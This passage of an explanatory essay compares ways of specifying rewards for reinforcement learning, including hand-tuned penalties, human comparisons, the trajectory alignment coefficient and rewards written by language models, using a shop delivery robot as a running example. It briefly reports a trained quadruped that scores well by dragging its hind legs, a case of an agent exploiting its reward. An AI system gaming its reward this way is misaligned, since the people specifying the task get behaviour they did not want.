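| Approach | What people supply | Work that studies have measured |
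|---|---|---|
| Hand-written penalties | Terms, coefficients, repeated training runs | 44 to 50 adjustments to eight Lunar Lander weights; nine tuning rounds for one walking task |
| Calculated penalties | Labels for unsafe states | No study appears to have timed people |
| Explicit limits | A cost function and a limit for each hazard | Three tuning rounds for the same walking task |
| Comparisons | Judgements, instructions for judges, runs to compare | 700 judgements per simulated robot task; under an hour for a backflip |
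| Preference distributions | A probability for each outcome | No study appears to have timed people |

These figures can't be used to rank the approaches because they measure different kinds of work. The people who adjusted the Lunar Lander weights all had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their jobs. The contractors who compared clips of robots needed only a sentence or two of instructions. None of the figures includes the checking a shop would want before letting the robot near customers.

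### Rules first, comparisons afterwards

Researchers could compare the two approaches cleanly by having the same people specify one task twice, once by writing a reward and once by comparing runs, and then training an agent on each result. Nobody appears to have published such a test with more than a handful of people. The backflip experiment comes close, but the researchers wrote the reward and compared the runs themselves.

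In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) ran a larger study with written rules in place of a reward. They asked 31 people to draw traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of a simulated factory, where they could mark roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Each person drew 21 rules on average. The robot at first obeyed every rule. The program then showed each person up to 20 pairs of routes, with each route's duration and the rules it broke, and used their choices to work out how much time saved would justify breaking each rule. A whole session took about an hour.

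All but one of the participants accepted at least one route that broke their own rules, and they did so in 44% of the comparisons. Under the original rules, the robot's journeys took 1.81 times as long as they would have with no rules. After the comparisons, they took 1.55 times as long, which is 14% less time than under the original rules. People who had drawn the most rules tended to accept the most exceptions, because they had not foreseen how much their rules would slow the robot.

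The comparisons set the weights, but people had already supplied the list of rules by hand. The study measured speed and predictability, not harm, and a robot that ignores a slow zone gets faster whether or not the zone mattered. The study's interface also showed people how much time was at stake, whereas a judge watching two clips of the delivery robot gets no figure for the chance of a breakage.

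Some participants found the choices frustrating. If a route broke one minor rule and one important one, they had to reject the whole route, and the program could not identify which rule had caused the rejection. Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could satisfy. Almost half of the participants wanted to go back and change their rules.

People are also poor judges of whether they have finished specifying their preferences. Wilde and colleagues asked participants to rate their own specification out of ten at each stage, and the average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 even though the comparisons had overturned many of the rules. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), users rated a series of pairwise questions as covering their preferences well, but lowered that rating significantly once they saw the test cases.

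#### Fewer questions, longer lists

When somebody has listed the relevant features beforehand, a few comparisons can be enough. *CRED* (2026), which presents a method for choosing informative questions, gave participants six comparisons per task. In a tabletop task where the robot should not pass over electronics, the learned weights had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true ones. Two other ways of choosing the questions reached 0.75 and 0.51. Six answers are far fewer than the 700 that a general reward model needed, but they can only set weights for the listed features, while a general reward model can in principle learn about a hazard nobody listed.

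The number of labels is also an unreliable measure of human time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools. They gave 87% more preferences with the tool that let them compare groups of runs than with the one that showed pairs, and the resulting policies earned 61% more reward. The experts still found the pairwise tool easier to use.

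Comparisons mainly save physical effort relative to demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire on which people rate such things as mental demand, physical demand and frustration. Physical demand was 3.8 for answering preference questions and 31.7 for guiding a robot arm by hand, though the ratings for guiding the arm came from an earlier study. There was no evidence that answering the questions took more mental work.

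### Scoring a reward against a person's choices

Much of the cost of trial and error comes from training an agent to find out what a reward does. The trajectory alignment coefficient, the score that helped some of the Lunar Lander designers, avoids this. It takes pairs of runs that a person has ranked, works out which run in each pair the reward function would rank higher, and counts the agreements:

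coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means the reward reverses the person's ranking. Potential-based shaping does not change the score as long as the runs start from the same situation.

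Suppose the shop's owner thinks a broken shelf is as bad as 60 steps, and the designer writes c = 20.

| What the owner ranks | Value at c = 60 | Value at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A clean short run | 14 | 14 |
| A clean long run | 10 | 10 |
| A short run that breaks the shelf | −46 | −6 |
| A policy of always taking the short route | 8 | 12 |

Both penalties rank single runs the same way, so the written reward scores a perfect 1 on the first three rows. The fourth row is a gamble with a 90% chance of a clean run and a 10% chance of a breakage. Including it gives six pairs, and the reward ranks five of them correctly, so the score drops to (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Muslimani and colleagues allow for this by defining the coefficient over gambles as well as single runs. Somebody still has to think of the gamble and know its odds, and the one pair the reward gets wrong may be the one that decides the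 route.

In their first study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. They picked the better one 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, and their workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long with it, though that difference was not statistically significant. These times exclude the work of ranking the runs, which took no expert time in this study because the ranking came from the task's own score.

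For Lunar Lander, one of the researchers did do that work and judged 148 pairs of clips. The coefficient cut the designers' reported workload by 30%, but they still made dozens of adjustments. Muslimani and colleagues therefore tried having a program adjust the reward. Their training objective gives each comparison a score of

y × tanh(α × difference in return)

where y is 1 if the judge preferred the first run and −1 if the judge preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the score responds. The tanh curve levels off, so one mistaken label cannot dominate the result. Rewards learned this way matched or beat those learned with the usual loss on Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks. Both sides of that comparison are learned rewards, so it leaves open how much better a program does than a person with the same 148 judgements.

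Researchers disagree about how many judgements the coefficient needs. In the grid world, scores based on 12 ranked runs, which make 66 pairs, closely tracked scores based on 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a racing game the coefficient predicted which agents people would prefer only once there were enough preferences. The project had 400 preferences for this test but collected at most 40 in its main experiments, so the coefficient probably helped little in those experiments.

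### Questions about runs that never happened

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a judge compare invented outcomes, and they use the same coefficient to grade the rewards learned from those comparisons. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, draw up the features. They discuss what people might want, drop whatever the agent cannot measure, and write each remaining objective as a feature, a small Python function with a plausible range. A program then generates outcomes by drawing a total for each feature from its range. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

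The tests covered lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, with two different "true" rewards for each. No people took part. In some tests, a program judged pairs using the true reward and gave either 1,000 error-free or 2,000 noisy answers. In others, Google's Gemini 3 read a description of the goals and judged each pair by a majority of three answers. For comparison, the researchers also asked Gemini to write the reward directly from the same description. The table gives the alignment coefficient for four of the six objectives, with results from noisy answers in the last column.

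| Objective | Model writes the reward | Model judges pairs from the same description | Program judges pairs by the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: limit illness, restrictions and changes of policy | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Insulin: protect the patient's health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Insulin: keep costs down | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Highway: raise average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

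The gain is large for the first insulin objective and small elsewhere. The method did badly on the other highway objective, which is more relevant to safety because it includes collisions, following distances and smooth driving. With the ordinary description, judging pairs worked less well than writing the reward directly. With a more detailed description that stated the trade-offs in numbers, judging pairs scored 0.20 and writing the reward scored 0.17.

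The remaining pandemic objective adds a political penalty for tightening the rules when infections are low. The method scored 0.73 when the judge used the true reward, but 0.32 when Gemini worked from the detailed description. Most of the loss seems to come from turning the description into judgements.

The list of features matters as much as the answers. When the researchers skipped the models' discussion and used the agent's raw observations as features, the two insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07.

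Contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. At that rate, a person could give 1,000 answers in roughly an hour. Two columns of invented totals are probably harder to compare than two videos, and some of the invented outcomes are physically impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could judge them sensibly. They also graded the rewards without training agents on them, because training required too many resources, so a reward with a high score could still contain the same kind of error as c = 20.

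### Rewards written by language models

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) traces the idea of having a language model write the reward to two 2023 systems, Text2Reward and Eureka. Text2Reward turned a description of the environment into reward code and refined it with human feedback. Eureka automated the manual trial and error that researchers call "graduate student descent". Its language model writes several rewards, a program trains an agent on each, and the model uses statistics on the reward's components to revise the code.

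Statistics can hide a bad result, such as when a four-legged robot meant to trot pushes itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones, but still earns a high reward for moving forward. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second model that reviews videos of each trained robot and describes what is wrong. The system keeps a branching record of every reward it has tried and the outcome. One model proposes the next change, another criticises it, and a third selects which earlier reward to revise.

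They compared this with five other methods. One of them, LAPP, learns a reward from a language model's preferences between runs. LAPP normally adds a hand-written reward, but the researchers removed it. The comparison is therefore between rewards written by a language model and rewards learned from a language model's preferences, on the same tasks. The table shows percentage scores based mainly on whether the feet touched the ground in the right pattern.

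| Requested movement | Eureka | ROOT | LAPP, preferences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 80 | 87 | 0 |
| Pace | 75 | 78 | 7 |
| Canter | 1 | 71 | 71 |
| Sideways crab crawl | 2 | 48 | 31 |
| Spider creep | 1 | 36 | 54 |

Neither approach was better on every task. Learned preferences failed on the two ordinary gaits and did best on the strangest one. Human evaluators preferred ROOT's robots to the other methods' robots in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a modest lead. All these tasks concern style and speed, so they give little evidence about whether a model would choose a sensible penalty for an accident.

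This work takes little human effort but a lot of computing. In ROOT's experiments, each candidate reward required training a new policy from scratch for 20 to 98 million simulated steps. *RF-Agent* (2026), which also searches through a tree of rewards, lists repeated training as its main limitation. The model calls are cheap by comparison. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) puts a single GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 cents.

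Such systems weaken the premise that people write penalties by hand, but the rewards still contain penalties. Suppose the shop's owner asks a model to write a reward for a robot that delivers quickly and doesn't damage anything. The model might well write 20 points for a delivery, −1 per step and −10 for a breakage. The robot would then take the short route. The owner never saw the −10 and the model had no information about what a shelf was worth, so nobody really decided how heavily to penalize a breakage. Despite its title, *The End of Reward Engineering* warns that models can write plausible but unsafe rewards. It recommends restricting them to safe templates, testing in simulation and, where safety is critical, having a person approve every change.

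*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) divides the work differently. People state their objectives in a guided procedure, an algorithm picks a low-cost set of reward terms that covers those objectives without redundancy, and comparisons narrow down the weights. This should prevent double counting, such as penalising the delivery robot twice for battery use. People would still have to identify the glass shelf as a concern, but they would no longer have to decide how many points it is worth.

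### The documents behind the labels

Comparisons and model-written rewards both start from instructions in ordinary language. Companies give human raters guidelines, as DeepSeek did for its safety labels. A constitution gives similar guidance to a language model that judges in their place, as a list of principles for picking the better answer. In experiments, the instructions can be very direct. *CRED* told participants which behaviour to prefer, so their answers mostly measure how well a method recovers an instruction already written down.

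The goal descriptions used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show what such a document has to contain. A language model wrote them to resemble what a careful person might produce, with sections on what the agent should achieve, what it should avoid and how it should make trade-offs. The pandemic description advises against strict rules that would prevent only "a very small number of cases", but the judge has to decide how many that is. The more detailed version equates one extra percentage point of the population in critical condition with the full penalty for the strictest lockdown, which amounts to specifying a penalty coefficient in words.

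A judge can also faithfully follow a flawed description. The description for the cheaper insulin policy sums up the strategy as "Spend the least amount of money possible while keeping the patient alive." This strategy accepts high blood sugar whenever treatment would cost more than it saved in hospital fees. Few patients would want this policy, but the method scored 0.89 on this objective, its second-best result with such descriptions.

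People misstate their wishes in writing as well. Li and colleagues gave 388 people five minutes each to tell GPT-4 their preferences about news articles, email formats or the ethics of stealing bread. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. On email formats, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written paragraphs than with no information, though this may have been chance. In all three areas, answering the model's yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than writing a paragraph, and people generally found it less demanding.

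For the delivery robot, a guideline might tell raters to prefer the undamaged run unless it is much slower. If a rater takes "much slower" to mean more than 20 extra steps, the reward model will learn a penalty of about 20, and the robot will use the short route. If the rater takes it to mean more than 50, the model will learn a penalty of about 50, and the robot will go around. The owner could remove the ambiguity by writing "more than 50 extra steps" in the guideline, which anyone in the shop could read and dispute, but would first have to choose that number.
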